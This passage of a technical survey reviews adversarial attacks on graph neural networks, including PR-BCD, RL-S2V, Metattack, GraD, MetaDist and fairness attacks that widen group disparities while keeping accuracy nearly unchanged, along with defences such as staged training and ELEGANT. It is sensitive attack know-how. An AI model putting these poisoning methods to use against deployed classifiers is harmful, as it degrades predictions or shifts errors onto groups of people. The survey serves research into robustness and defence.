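| Masked cross-entropy | Weak | Strong | None |
| Tanh margin | Very weak | Strongest | Fades with distance from the boundary |

The Carlini–Wagner loss is the margin, held constant once the prediction is wrong. This keeps the attack from using its budget on misclassified nodes, but the attack may still use all of it on nodes classified with high confidence without changing any of their predictions. Masked cross-entropy counts only correctly classified nodes. In a greedy attack on PubMed, it reduced accuracy by about twice as much as ordinary cross-entropy.

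However, masking hardly improved PGD. Once a node was misclassified, it no longer contributed to the gradient, so the next budget cut could weaken the edges that had flipped it. The node was then classified correctly again, and the process repeated. The tanh margin avoids this by pushing nodes a little past the boundary. It applies tanh to the reversed margin, and its slope is 1 at the boundary, 0.42 at a margin of ±1, and 0.01 at ±3.

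Xu and colleagues got similar results from the two objectives they tried, but this doesn't contradict the finding, because both objectives have flaws and the budget in their test was 0.10 edges per node, compared with 0.02 in the PubMed test. Waste matters more when the budget is smaller. Cross-entropy is often good enough for an attack on a single node, since there is no other node to waste the budget on.

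PGD's advantage over greedy search also depends on the choice of objective. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes gradient-based search over fractional edges as much better than the classical greedy method, and the results on Cora and Citeseer above support this. But when Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues used masked cross-entropy for their greedy attack and the tanh margin for PGD, the greedy attack did slightly better. With a budget of 10% of Cora ML's edges, it reduced the GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.1%, while PGD reduced it to 66.2%.

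### Sampling edges in large graphs

PGD stores a number for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the graph's size. An attack on PubMed takes about 20 GB. For a citation network of 111 million papers, the adjacency matrix alone would take 49 million GB if it stored every pair.

Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues solved this with projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which works on a random block of candidate edges at a time. After each PGD step, it replaces candidates whose values are zero with new random ones. If more than half the block would remain, it also drops the weakest candidates to make room. After a set number of rounds, it stops replacing candidates and fine-tunes the ones it has. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) describes the last step as drawing several graphs from the resulting probabilities and returning the best.

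PR-BCD examines only a small part of the search space. Mujkanovic and colleagues used it on a citation network of 169,000 papers, with blocks of one million edges and 200 rounds of sampling. Even with no overlap between blocks, this covers only 1.4% of the 14 billion possible links. That can be enough because the attacker needs good edges, not the best ones. On Cora ML, where PGD also fits into memory, PR-BCD reduced the GCN's accuracy to 64.5%, slightly lower than PGD did.

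On a network of 2.4 million products, changing about 2% of the edges reduced accuracy to below 60%, roughly the level of an MLP. Those changes involve more than a million edges, though, and few real attackers could create that many.

PR-BCD also works on single targets. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues compared it with SGA, an attack that uses a linear surrogate like Nettack's and considers only a small part of the graph. The table shows how often each attack flipped a prediction of a GCN with fixed weights. The budget is given as a share of the target's links.

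| Graph | Attack | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | PR-BCD | 38% | 65% | 96% |
| Cora ML | SGA | 36% | 51% | 82% |
| 169,000-paper network | PR-BCD | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| 169,000-paper network | SGA | 58% | 90% | 98% |

PR-BCD attacks the GCN directly rather than through a surrogate, which probably explains part of its advantage. It was also slightly stronger than Nettack on Cora ML.

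When the GCN was retrained on the altered Cora ML graph, PR-BCD's success rates rose to 46%, 79% and 97%. The increase is surprising if poisoning is the harder attack. It may be because a quarter of the targets had very small margins, and retraining can flip such predictions even without an attack.

### Attacks that need less knowledge

PR-BCD needs the network's weights, which a real attacker may not have. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced RL-S2V, an attack that needs only the network's predicted labels. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The program changes some edges and receives a reward of 1 if the prediction is wrong and −1 if it is right. To limit the number of options, it chooses one end of an edge first and then the other. For Cora, this replaces one choice among about 7.3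 million options with two choices among 2,708 papers.

In the node classification test, RL-S2V could delete one edge within two links of the target and could not add any. Trying every allowed deletion therefore gave the best result any attack could achieve under these limits. The table gives the GCN's accuracy.

| Graph | No attack | Random deletion | RL-S2V | Best possible deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
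| Cora | 81.0% | 78.5% | 71.2% | 70.7% |
| Citeseer | 71.6% | 67.6% | 62.7% | 62.5% |
| PubMed | 79.9% | 79.0% | 72.8% | 71.8% |
| Payment network | 88.7% | 87.4% | 85.4% | 85.2% |

On Cora, RL-S2V did 95% of the possible damage, and an attack with access to gradients did no better. Hiding the weights and gradients therefore offered almost no protection in this test. But a typical paper has few edges nearby to delete, so the result may not carry over to adding edges, where an attacker has far more options.

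Dai and colleagues then let the trained program attack new papers without querying the network about them. It lowered accuracy on Cora from 80.2% to 75.0%, about 55% of the largest possible drop. The network's mistakes are therefore regular enough for an attacker to learn a general strategy.

Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, went further and selected nodes without using the model's predictions or weights. Their attack changes node features rather than edges, so it isn't a structural attack, but it uses the graph's structure to choose which nodes to alter. It considers random walks of a few steps starting from each node. Nodes where many walks end have a large influence on other nodes' representations.

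Altering the most influential nodes raised the loss almost in proportion to the size of the change, but the error rate soon stopped rising. The same gap between loss and errors weakens cross-entropy attacks. The chosen nodes tended to influence the same targets, so Ma, Ding and Mei added a rule that skips nodes close to those already chosen and favours nodes that reach new targets.

The attack altered 1% of the nodes and excluded the 10% with the most links, since an attacker is unlikely to control celebrity accounts. On Citeseer, the GCN's accuracy fell from 75.1% to 65.1%, compared with 71.3% when the altered nodes were chosen at random. On Cora, it fell from 85.6% to 78.5%, and choosing the permitted nodes with the most links worked just as well (78.2%). The experiment did, however, use some information from the network, in the form of averaged gradients that determined which features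 to change and in which direction. These gradients substituted for an attacker's knowledge of the subject.

### Distorting a neighbourhood without knowing the task

An attacker may not even know what the network is for. Sharma, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, proposed an attack for this case called GRAND, short for "Graph Attack via Neighborhood Distortion". (An unrelated defence is also called GRAND.) It tries to change which nodes are near the target as much as possible. If N is the set of nodes within k links before the attack and N′ is the set afterwards, the distortion is

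δ = 1 − |N ∩ N′| / |N ∪ N′|.

For example, if a target has ten nodes within two links and a false edge brings in ten more, the old and new sets share ten of 20 nodes and δ is 0.5. Sharma and colleagues proved that finding the edges with the greatest distortion is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in all cases. GRAND therefore uses reinforcement learning to choose edges. Its reward comes from a network that learns to represent neighbourhoods without labels.

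With one edge, GRAND reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora by 19.2% of its original value, from 81.6% to about 66%. RL-S2V reduced it by 3.4%, and GF-Attack, another attack that doesn't need labels, reduced it by 5.0%. With five edges, the reductions were 42.5% for GRAND, 7.6% for RL-S2V and 22.6% for GF-Attack.

GRAND did not always outperform its rivals. With a single edge, it reduced the accuracy of GraphSAGE, another graph neural network, by 2.6% on Cora, less than either rival. GF-Attack also did better than GRAND against the GCN on Citeseer with 20 edges (67.5% compared with 61.2%).

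One likely weakness of δ is that it counts new neighbours regardless of their class. Ten new neighbours on the target's own topic distort the neighbourhood as much as ten on another topic, but they would probably help the GCN classify the target. In practice, the edges that caused the most distortion tended to lead to papers with different words and few links, which Nettack also favours, but these correlations were weak (−0.20 for word similarity and −0.15 for number of links).

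### GOttack and nodes at the edge of the graph

Alom, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *GOttack*, kept Nettack's surrogate and scoring but considered fewer candidates. In patterns of up to five connected nodes, a node can occupy 73 different positions, called orbits. Orbits 15 and 18 are at the end of a chain, three or four links from another end of the pattern. GOttack considers only nodes that occupy these two orbits more often than any others, and adds or removes a link between the target and the one with the highest Nettack score. They reasoned that peripheral nodes are far from most targets and so probably belong to a different class.

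Alom and colleagues noticed that Nettack often chose these nodes anyway:

| Graph | Share of all nodes | Share of Nettack's first choices |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 24.0% | 77.0% |
| Citeseer | 22.0% | 51.6% |
| PolBlogs | 9.4% | 97.5% |
| PubMed | 20.1% | 25.0% |
| BlogCatalog | 3.3% | 2.5% |

The preference is strong in only three of the five graphs, although they call this a universal strategy. The preference is slight on PubMed, and on BlogCatalog, a heterophilous network of blogs, Nettack chose these nodes no more often than it would have by chance.

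Alom and colleagues tested GOttack as a poisoning attack, changing one edge per target. The GCN then misclassified 41.5% of targets on Cora, compared with 34.1% for Nettack and 41.1% for both SGA and PR-BCD. As GOttack's overall rate, they report the median of 15 results across three networks and five graphs, which is 52.1%, the highest of the attacks tested. But its mean is 45.9%, slightly below SGA's 46.3%.

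GOttack's speed advantage over Nettack also varies. It took 512 seconds on BlogCatalog, compared with 917 for Nettack, but on PubMed both took about 245 seconds. SGA was faster than GOttack on four of the five graphs.

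## Metattack, an attack on the training graph

A poisoning attacker has to anticipate how each changed edge will affect the weights the network learns. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced Metattack, the first poisoning attack designed to lower accuracy over the whole graph.

### Two nested problems

Whoever trains the network looks for the weights θ that minimise the training loss on the graph they have. The attacker chooses that graph, knowing that training will follow:

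minimise L_atk(θ*, A′) over A′, where θ* minimises L_train(θ, A′).

A′ is the adjacency matrix after the attack, and L_atk is a loss that falls as the network makes more errors. This is a bilevel problem because the attacker must solve the inner training problem to evaluate any choice of A′.

The attacker wants errors on the unlabelled papers but doesn't know their topics, so can't compute the loss on them. Zügner and Günnemann tried two substitutes for that loss. Meta-Train raises the loss on the labelled papers, since a network that fits its training data badly will probably do badly elsewhere too. Meta-Self trains a surrogate on the clean graph, takes its predictions for the unlabelled papers as their labels (called pseudo-labels), and raises the loss on those. The surrogate still trains only on real labels.

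### A gradient through training

Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that engineers choose before training starts. One way to tune them is to calculate how a small change in a setting would affect the loss at the end of training. Metattack treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter and tunes it to make the trained network perform worse.

Training is a series of small steps:

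θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α ∇L_train(θₜ, A),

where α is the learning rate. Every step uses A, so the final weights θ_T depend on A as well. By the chain rule, the gradient for the attacker is

dL_atk/dA = ∂L_atk/∂A + (∂L_atk/∂θ_T) · (dθ_T/dA).

The term ∂L_atk/∂A is the direct effect of an edge on the averages when the weights stay fixed. The product after it is the effect through the weights, which Metattack calculates by working backwards through all the training steps (100 in the experiments).

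A network with a single weight w shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose w starts at 0, a paper's score is w times its aggregated value, and a positive score means topic A. The only labelled paper is on topic A and has the value 1. The loss is half the squared distance between its score and 1, and the learning rate is 1, so one training step sets w to the paper's value, 1. A test paper elsewhere in the graph also has the value 1, so its score is 1 and the network correctly assigns it to topic A.

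Now suppose a false link changes the labelled paper's value to −1. The same training step gives w = −1. The labelled paper still gets a perfect score, (−1) × (−1) = 1. But the test paper's score is −1, so its predicted topic is wrong, even though nothing near it has changed. An attacker who held w fixed would have calculated that the link had no effect on the test paper's score.

Metattack uses this gradient to choose one edge at a time:

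1. Train the surrogate, the same linear GCN as in Nettack, on the current graph.
2. Calculate the gradient for every pair of papers, reversing its sign for pairs that already share a link, because there the attacker can only delete.
3. Change the most damaging pair that leaves no paper without links and barely alters the distribution of link counts.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

On Cora ML, a budget of 5% requires training the surrogate about 400 times. The attack also needs a gradient for every pair of nodes, which limits it to graphs of up to about 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card.

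### Accuracy after poisoning

Zügner and Günnemann trained the networks from scratch on the attacked graphs, with labels for 10% of the nodes. The table shows the GCN's accuracy in percent by share of edges changed. Metattack here is the Meta-Self version, and DICE is the random attack that removes same-class links and adds cross-class ones.

| Graph | Attack | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
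| Cora ML | Metattack | 83.4 | 83.0 | 75.5 | 65.5 |
| Cora ML | DICE | 83.4 | 83.4 | 82.0 | 80.5 |
| Citeseer | Metattack | 71.5 | 70.8 | 65.4 | 61.4 |
| Citeseer | DICE | 71.5 | 71.6 | 71.1 | 70.3 |
| PolBlogs | Metattack | 93.6 | 88.6 | 77.5 | 73.9 |
| PolBlogs | DICE | 93.6 | 92.3 | 88.8 | 85.6 |

Changing 1% of the edges had almost no effect on the two citation networks. At 10%, Metattack lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora ML by 18 points, compared with three for DICE, even though DICE uses every true label. Pseudo-labels did not always help the attack. At 10%, Meta-Train did more damage than Meta-Self on Cora ML (62.7%) and PolBlogs (71.3%).

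Changing 5% of Citeseer's edges, about 188 links, made the GCN perform worse than a logistic regression that used only the papers' words.

The attack also transferred to DeepWalk. With 5% of edges changed, DeepWalk's accuracy on PolBlogs fell from 94.7% to 41.0%, worse than guessing between the two classes. When attackers saw only 30% of the nodes, a 10% budget lowered the GCN's accuracy to 78.8% on Cora ML but made practically no difference on Citeseer.

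### The damage is in the weights

To find out where the errors come from, Zügner and Günnemann trained one GCN on the clean Cora ML graph and another on a version with 25% of its edges changed, then tested each network on the other's graph. The cleanly trained network was 85% accurate on the clean graph and 83% accurate on the altered one, so Metattack's edges would make a poor evasion attack, which changes the graph only after training. The network trained on the altered graph was right only about half the time, even on the clean graph.

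An attack that ignored how changes to the graph affect the trained weights was also weak. With 5% of edges changed, accuracy on Cora ML was still 82.8%. But the attacker doesn't need the exact gradient. A version of Meta-Train that needs less computation, because it adds up ordinary gradients from every stage of training, lowered accuracy to 78.2%, compared with 78.0% for the full calculation.

About 81% of Metattack's changes on Cora ML were added links, and most of those joined papers on different topics. DICE also adds such links but does far less damage, so something else must make Metattack effective. Zügner and Günnemann left this question open, and later researchers have proposed several answers.

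### False links around the training papers

One answer is that Metattack makes the training papers unrepresentative. Zhan and Pei (2021), in *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, found that its changes to Cora were concentrated around the labelled papers used for training. When the attack changed 20% of all edges, the changes among the training papers outnumbered the original links between them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense From a Data Distribution Perspective*, also found that attacks spread their edges very unevenly. *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (2024) looks for the cause in how Metattack computes its gradients.

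*Dealing with the Unevenness* reports that more than 95% of Metattack's changes on Cora touched at least one training paper. With 25% of edges changed, training papers shared a topic with 42% of their neighbours on average, compared with 70% for other papers. A network trained on this graph learns from neighbourhoods unlike those of the papers it has to classify. For example, if a paper labelled "genetic algorithms" is averaged with neighbours about reinforcement learning, the network might learn to associate reinforcement learning words with genetic algorithms.

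Metattack's concentration on edges that touch training papers contributes to the damage. The attack became significantly weaker when the researchers barred it from changing those edges, and it worked about as well as the unrestricted attack when they let it change only those edges.

If the damage depends on which papers supply the labels, using other labels should undo much of it. Zhan and Pei tested this on Cora by training on the validation set, a separate 10% of papers whose labels people normally use to tune a network. The GCN's accuracy rose from 71.6% to 81.2% with 10% of edges changed, and from 55.9% to 80.5% with 20%. In each comparison, the poisoned graph and the papers' words were the same for both sets of labels.

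This is strong evidence for the distribution account, but swapping the sets works as a defence only if the attacker doesn't expect it. Otherwise, the attacker could concentrate on the validation papers instead. Zhan and Pei also built an attack that doesn't depend on a particular training set. It gets pseudo-labels by clustering the graph, divides the papers into several groups, and calculates Metattack's gradient with each group in turn as the training set. It then favours edges that score well for all the groups. Spreading the damage generally takes a larger budget.

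The location of the changed edges explains only part of Metattack's effect. Zhan and Pei restricted DICE to changes in or next to the training set. At a budget of 50%, this raised its error rate by 56% relative to ordinary DICE, but at low budgets it made little difference. Metattack does serious damage by changing 5% of edges, so it must also be choosing more damaging edges than a random attack in the same area would.

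### Where the budget goes

Metattack uses cross-entropy, so it too wastes budget on papers that the surrogate already misclassifies. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias*, traced the waste to a single factor. If p is the probability that the surrogate gives a paper's pseudo-label, the gradient of log p is

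∇ log p = (1/p) · ∇p.

A paper with p = 0.1 therefore gets a weight of 10, compared with 2.5 for one with p = 0.4. Lowering p increases the weight further, so the attack keeps targeting papers it has already flipped. Liu and colleagues call this gradient bias. Their attack, GraD, removes the factor 1/p by minimising the sum of the probabilities themselves.

With 5% of edges changed, GraD reduced a GCN's accuracy to 71.4% on Cora, compared with 75.8% for Metattack. The figures were 55.8% and 60.4% on Citeseer, and 69.5% and 75.8% on PolBlogs. On Cora ML, GraD lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points more than Metattack did, and it was slightly weaker than Metattack against GraphSAGE on PolBlogs.

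The distribution of probabilities also fits the explanation. Metattack left many papers with either very high or very low p, while GraD left fewer at both extremes. The explanation accounts for the difference between the two attacks, but not for why training on a poisoned graph goes wrong.

### MetaDist and soft pseudo-labels

*Surrogate as Teacher* (Peng and Xu, 2026) keeps Metattack's loop but changes the attack's objective. Its attack, MetaDist, uses soft pseudo-labels, which include the surrogate's probabilities for all topics. A hard pseudo-label records only one topic, even if the surrogate was barely more confident in it than in another.

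These probabilities come from the teacher, a surrogate trained on the clean graph. A second surrogate, the student, trains on the current poisoned graph, and the attack chooses edges that drive the student's predictions away from the teacher's. After each edge change, the teacher takes one small training step based on the student's gradient to keep its predictions up to date.

MetaDist measures disagreement with the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

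Σ q log(q/p),

where q is the student's probability for a topic, p is now the teacher's, and the sum runs over all topics. The ordinary KL divergence swaps q and p. The choice determines which papers attract the budget. The table gives the size of the gradient in an example with two topics, where the teacher gives the original topic a probability of 0.9.

| Student's probability for the original topic | Cross-entropy | GraD | Reverse KL |
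|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 0.05 | 1.90 | 0.10 | 0.49 |

Unlike cross-entropy, GraD and reverse KL concentrate on papers near the decision boundary, but reverse KL still pushes misclassified papers further from it. That uses some of the attack's budget on papers that are already misclassified, but it may help the errors persist when someone else trains a different network. In the experiments, GraD's errors mostly had confidences between 0.4 and 0.7, while many of MetaDist's were close to 1.

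Peng and Xu compared the attacks at a budget of 5%. These are the accuracies of a GCN trained on each graph:

| Graph | No attack | Metattack | GraD | MetaDist with ordinary KL | MetaDist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.8 | 75.2 | 69.5 | 75.0 | 67.2 |
| Citeseer | 72.1 | 68.3 | 60.5 | 67.4 | 57.6 |
| PolBlogs | 95.2 | 77.6 | 74.4 | 75.0 | 68.1 |
| Cora ML | 85.6 | 80.6 | 79.9 | 78.6 | 73.8 |

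MetaDist beat the strongest earlier attack on each graph by 1.6 to 6.0 points. Most of the gain disappeared when Peng and Xu used the ordinary KL divergence, so soft labels contributed little on their own. Removing the changing teacher weakened the attack, leaving accuracy 1.1 to 4.4 points higher.

The attack also transferred to Pro-GNN, a defence that tries to repair the graph during training. On PolBlogs, Pro-GNN's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 85.6%, compared with 92.2% under GraD.

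### Does poisoning remove information?

Ai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness of GNNs against Structural Attacks*, explain the damage in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The information that the features X and the links A′ together carry about the labels Y splits into two parts:

I(X, A′; Y) = I(X; Y) + I(A′; Y | X).

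I(X; Y) is the information that the words alone give about the topics. I(A′; Y | X) is the information that the links add once the words are known. A structural attack can't change the words, so Ai and colleagues conclude that it is essentially a way to reduce I(A′; Y | X).

Suppose two topics are equally common, so there is one bit of uncertainty about a paper's topic. If the words provide 0.5 bits and the clean links another 0.3, the attacker can remove at most 0.3 bits, because mutual information is never negative. Even if the attacker removed all 0.3, an ideal classifier would do as well as one that used only the words.

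Metattack lowered the GCN's accuracy on Citeseer below that of a classifier that ignored the links, which a loss of information from the links can't explain. The validation-set experiment also contradicts that explanation, because the GCN reached 80.5% accuracy with the same words and the same poisoned links. Much of the information was still there, but the ordinary training procedure had failed to use it.

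Ai and colleagues support their account with an estimate of I(A′; Y | X) that fell along with accuracy while a GCN trained on a poisoned graph. But the true value depends only on the data, so it can't change during training, and the estimate must partly reflect what the network has learned.

They also argue that poisoned links do the most harm in combination with the original features, and they call this the pairwise effect. With 20% of edges changed on Cora, adding a little random noise to the features raised accuracy from 64.2% to 65.7%. Random noise can't add information about the topics, so this small gain also suggests a problem with training.

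### Learning from the words first

The remedy that Ai and colleagues derive from their account is to let the network learn from the features before the full poisoned structure can influence it. They propose two training schedules:

- Structural fine-tuning first trains the GCN with every paper linked only to itself, so that it learns from words alone. It then trains on the poisoned graph for just three to five rounds. An additional loss during these rounds encourages the network to learn from the structure.
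- Progressive structural training starts with a random subset of the links and adds more in stages, usually four. Each stage continues from the weights of the previous one, and the last stage uses all the links.

This table shows accuracy with 20% of edges changed:

| Graph | Attack | Ordinary GCN | Fine-tuning | Progressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Metattack | 64.2 | 79.4 | 81.1 |
| Cora | GraD | 73.2 | 79.6 | 77.4 |
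| Citeseer | Metattack | 59.6 | 73.7 | 69.8 |
| Citeseer | GraD | 67.8 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| PubMed | Metattack | 80.1 | 84.5 | 84.8 |
| PubMed | GraD | 80.1 | 83.4 | 84.4 |

Against Metattack on Cora, the gains were 15.2 percentage points for fine-tuning and 16.9 for progressive training, and accuracy on the clean graph stayed within half a point of the ordinary GCN's. The schedules also helped GCN-Jaccard, which deletes links between papers with few words in common. Its accuracy in the same test rose from 75.2% to 81.2% with fine-tuning and 80.0% with progressive training. (The paper's introduction swaps these last two figures.)

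GraD was weaker than Metattack on Cora and Citeseer here, whereas Liu and colleagues and Peng and Xu found it stronger at 5%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but GraD's advantage may depend on the experimental setup.

The schedules add no information to the graph, so their success is easier to explain if the attack works by damaging the weights. A network that has already learned which words go with which topics starts from good weights, and a few rounds on the poisoned graph may not be enough to spoil them. This explanation fits Ai and colleagues' finding that more than five rounds of fine-tuning did poison the network.

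The results were less reassuring on the citation network of 169,000 papers, which Ai and colleagues attacked with PR-BCD. With 10% of edges changed, the ordinary GCN's accuracy was 29.5%, compared with 41.5% for fine-tuning and 43.2% for progressive training. Both schedules still lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy relative to the clean graph.

Ai and colleagues assume an attacker with complete knowledge of the network, but their main tests used standard versions of Metattack, GraD and PR-BCD that were not adapted to the schedules. *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* does include adaptive attacks against its own defence, which trains the network on attacked graphs.

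An adaptive version of Metattack would be a natural way to test the schedules, because the attack already calculates a gradient through training. The attacker could train the surrogate with one of the schedules and look for edges that still do damage at the end. For progressive training, the attacker would have to average over many random subsets of links, which would make the attack slower but still possible. Until someone tries this, the gains on Cora show only that the schedules resist attacks planned for ordinary training.

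## Attacks that make errors unequal or confidence wrong

Nettack and Metattack are designed to cause errors, so an operator who regularly checks accuracy has some chance of noticing them. Other attacks can leave accuracy almost unchanged while shifting errors onto one group of people or making the network's confidence misleading.

### Statistical parity

Research on fairness mostly uses networks of people. Each person has a sensitive attribute, such as gender or home region, that puts them in group 0 or group 1. The network predicts a positive or negative outcome for each person, such as a high or low salary. Demographic parity requires the predictions to be independent of the sensitive attribute. With two outcomes, that means every group gets positive predictions at the same rate, as *FairProp* (2026) puts it. Hussain and colleagues measure the gap with the statistical parity difference,

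SPD = P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1),

where ŷ = 1 is a positive prediction and s is the person's group.

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people, 50 of them truly positive, and the network initially makes 5 false positive and 5 false negative errors in each group. An attack then changes the predictions so that all 10 errors in A are false positives and all 10 in B are false negatives.

| | Positive predictions in A | Positive predictions in B | Accuracy | SPD |
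|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 − 5 + 5 = 50 | 50 − 5 + 5 = 50 | 90% | 0 |
| After | 50 + 10 = 60 | 50 − 10 = 40 | 90% | 20 points |

Neither overall accuracy nor the accuracy within each group reveals the change. Hussain and colleagues rewrite the SPD to show which errors matter:

SPD = (FP₀ − FN₀)/n₀ − (FP₁ − FN₁)/n₁ + (r₀ − r₁).

FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives in each group, n is the group's size, and r is the share of its members who are truly positive. In the example, the SPD is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2. Because of the last term, even a perfect classifier has a nonzero SPD if r differs between the groups.

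The SPD can also miss unfairness. If all 20 errors fall on group A, 10 false positives and 10 false negatives, they cancel out and the SPD is 0. Hussain and colleagues therefore also compare how often the network correctly identifies truly positive people in each group. In this case, it identifies 80% of them in A and 100% in B.

### Adding links between groups

Hussain and colleagues studied a poisoning attacker who knows everyone's links, features and sensitive attributes, but only some of the true classes. The attacker predicts the rest with a surrogate GCN, then picks two sets of people and adds random links between them. Each of the four strategies has a two-letter name, in which the first letter shows whether the linked people have different (D) or equal (E) classes, and the second shows whether they have different or equal sensitive attributes.

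Their analysis assumes a homophilous graph, where cross-class links cause errors for the people they join and same-class links prevent errors. The table applies this assumption to links from truly positive members of group 1.

| Strategy | Linked to | Expected change in errors | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DD | Negative members of group 0 | More false negatives in group 1, more false positives in group 0 | Rises |
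| DE | Negative members of group 1 | More errors of both kinds in group 1 | Unpredictable |
| ED | Positive members of group 0 | Fewer false negatives in both groups | Unpredictable |
| EE | Each other | Fewer false negatives in group 1 | Falls |

DD works best because both of its effects push the SPD in the same direction. In simulated networks of 4,000 people, DD raised the SPD, and EE lowered it more slowly. DD's effect peaked and then shrank as the attacker added more links. Hussain and colleagues think it shrank because the attacked people's neighbourhoods had become distinctive enough for the retrained model to recognise, much as in the Cora experiment by Ma and colleagues.

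They then attacked three real networks. Pokec_z and Pokec_n are samples of about 67,000 and 66,000 users from a Slovak social network. The task is to predict a user's field of work, and the sensitive attribute is region. The third network has 20,111 computer scientists, with links between those who have written papers together. The task is to predict whether someone works on databases, and the sensitive attribute is gender.

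DD was the most effective strategy on all three datasets. On Pokec_z, adding 10% more links, or roughly 62,000, brought the absolute SPD to about 0.2. The clean network already favoured one group, and this attack widened the gap. Creating a gap of similar size in the opposite direction required adding 20% more links.

The fairness attack changed the SPD but barely affected accuracy. PR-BCD, which is designed to reduce accuracy, caused many more errors but had little effect on the SPD. The fairness attack also worked when the attacker had true labels for only 10% of the users.

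The analysis doesn't explain why accuracy held up. It predicts that DD only adds errors, and with groups of equal size, widening the gap by 10 points through new errors alone would lower accuracy by 5 points. If accuracy really stayed level, some other errors must have disappeared, as in the worked example, but the paper doesn't identify them.

Two networks designed for fairness, FairGNN and NIFTY, did not stop the attack. Neither did randomly dropping links during training, even when Hussain and colleagues dropped only DD links. They acknowledge that their analysis covers only the SPD and ignores people who get no new links. They also tested only adding links, which they chose at random within each set, so a more careful attacker could probably do more harm.

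Such links can also arise without an attacker. Hussain and colleagues warn that encouraging friendships between groups can put a disadvantaged group further behind if the new friends also have different class labels, even though such friendships may seem likely to make predictions fairer.

### Maximising unfairness with a limit on lost accuracy

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, made the need to stay unnoticed part of the attack itself. Their method, G-FairAttack, looks for the altered graph A′ that solves

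maximise L_fair(θ*, A′), subject to |L(θ*, A′) − L(θ*, A)| ≤ ε,

with at most Δ changed edges. L_fair is the gap in positive predictions on the test nodes, L is the cross-entropy on the training nodes, and θ* are the weights of a surrogate. In an evasion attack the surrogate trains on the clean graph, and in a poisoning attack it trains on the altered one.

The attacker doesn't know which fairness method the real network uses. Some methods penalise the gap in positive predictions, while others penalise different measures of how much the groups' predictions differ. G-FairAttack trains its surrogate to reduce the total variation between the two groups' scores,

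∫ |P₀(z) − P₁(z)| dz,

where P₀ and P₁ are the distributions of scores in each group. Zhang and colleagues proved that this is an upper bound on the other measures, in one case under an extra condition. A surrogate that makes the total variation small is therefore fair by those measures too.

The attack then changes one edge at a time. It scores each candidate change by how much it increases unfairness, minus a penalty for how much it changes the cross-entropy. Like Nettack, the attack tests each change directly instead of relying on gradients.

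Zhang and colleagues compared attacks on a Facebook network that could change up to 5% of the edges. The table shows the poisoning results, with the gap between groups in positive predictions given in percentage points. "Penalty" is a GCN whose training loss includes this gap. FairGNN trains against a second network that predicts the sensitive attribute from FairGNN's output. EDITS alters the edges and features before training to make the groups more alike.

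| Network | No attack | DD links | Metattack, adapted to fairness | G-FairAttack | Accuracy before and after G-FairAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 6.3 | 5.8 | 33.3 | 15.0 | 80.3%, 78.6% |
| Penalty | 4.6 | 1.4 | 9.5 | 15.7 | 80.4%, 78.0% |
| FairGNN | 2.7 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 10.6 | 80.4%, 77.9% |
| EDITS | 1.4 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 6.2 | 79.6%, 82.0% |

G-FairAttack was the strongest attack on all three networks built to be fair, but the adapted Metattack did far more damage to the ordinary GCN. Zhang and colleagues attribute the GCN result to the fairness term in their surrogate's training, which the GCN's training lacks.

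The attack lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 2.5 points on three of the four networks, which an attentive operator might notice. The limit ε applies to the surrogate's loss on training nodes, so it doesn't guarantee that the real network's test accuracy will stay the same.

DD links did surprisingly badly in this comparison, reducing the GCN's gap on Pokec_z from 8.4 to 2.5 points. One likely reason is that they worked against the group that was already ahead, so a small budget made the predictions more equal.

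Evasion results were weaker. G-FairAttack raised EDITS's gap on the Facebook network from 0.3 to 5.6 points, but random edge changes raised it to 4.7. FairGNN's gap rose from 2.0 to 3.2, a smaller change than the variation between the three runs.

### Defending fairness

Deleting links between people who differ in both group and class would miss most of G-FairAttack's changes. In the poisoning attack on the Facebook network, only 20% of the changed edges were of that kind, and 32% joined people of the same group and class.

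Zhang and colleagues consider EDITS a more promising defence because it rewires the graph after the attack. With strict enough settings, they argue, it would turn differently poisoned graphs into nearly the same graph. But it would also remove useful links, which would lower accuracy.

*Certified Defense on the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents ELEGANT, a defense that works with any trained network and can provide a fairness guarantee. The operator sets a limit on unfairness and lists the nodes an attacker might control. ELEGANT then randomly flips links and perturbs features at those nodes many times, and checks how often the predictions stay within the limit. If they stay within it often enough, a mathematical bound shows that no attack below a certain size can exceed the limit for the smoothed classifier, which combines the predictions from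 these randomized runs.

The guarantee covers only evasion attacks through the listed nodes, so it would not have stopped the poisoning attacks above.

### Papers with few links

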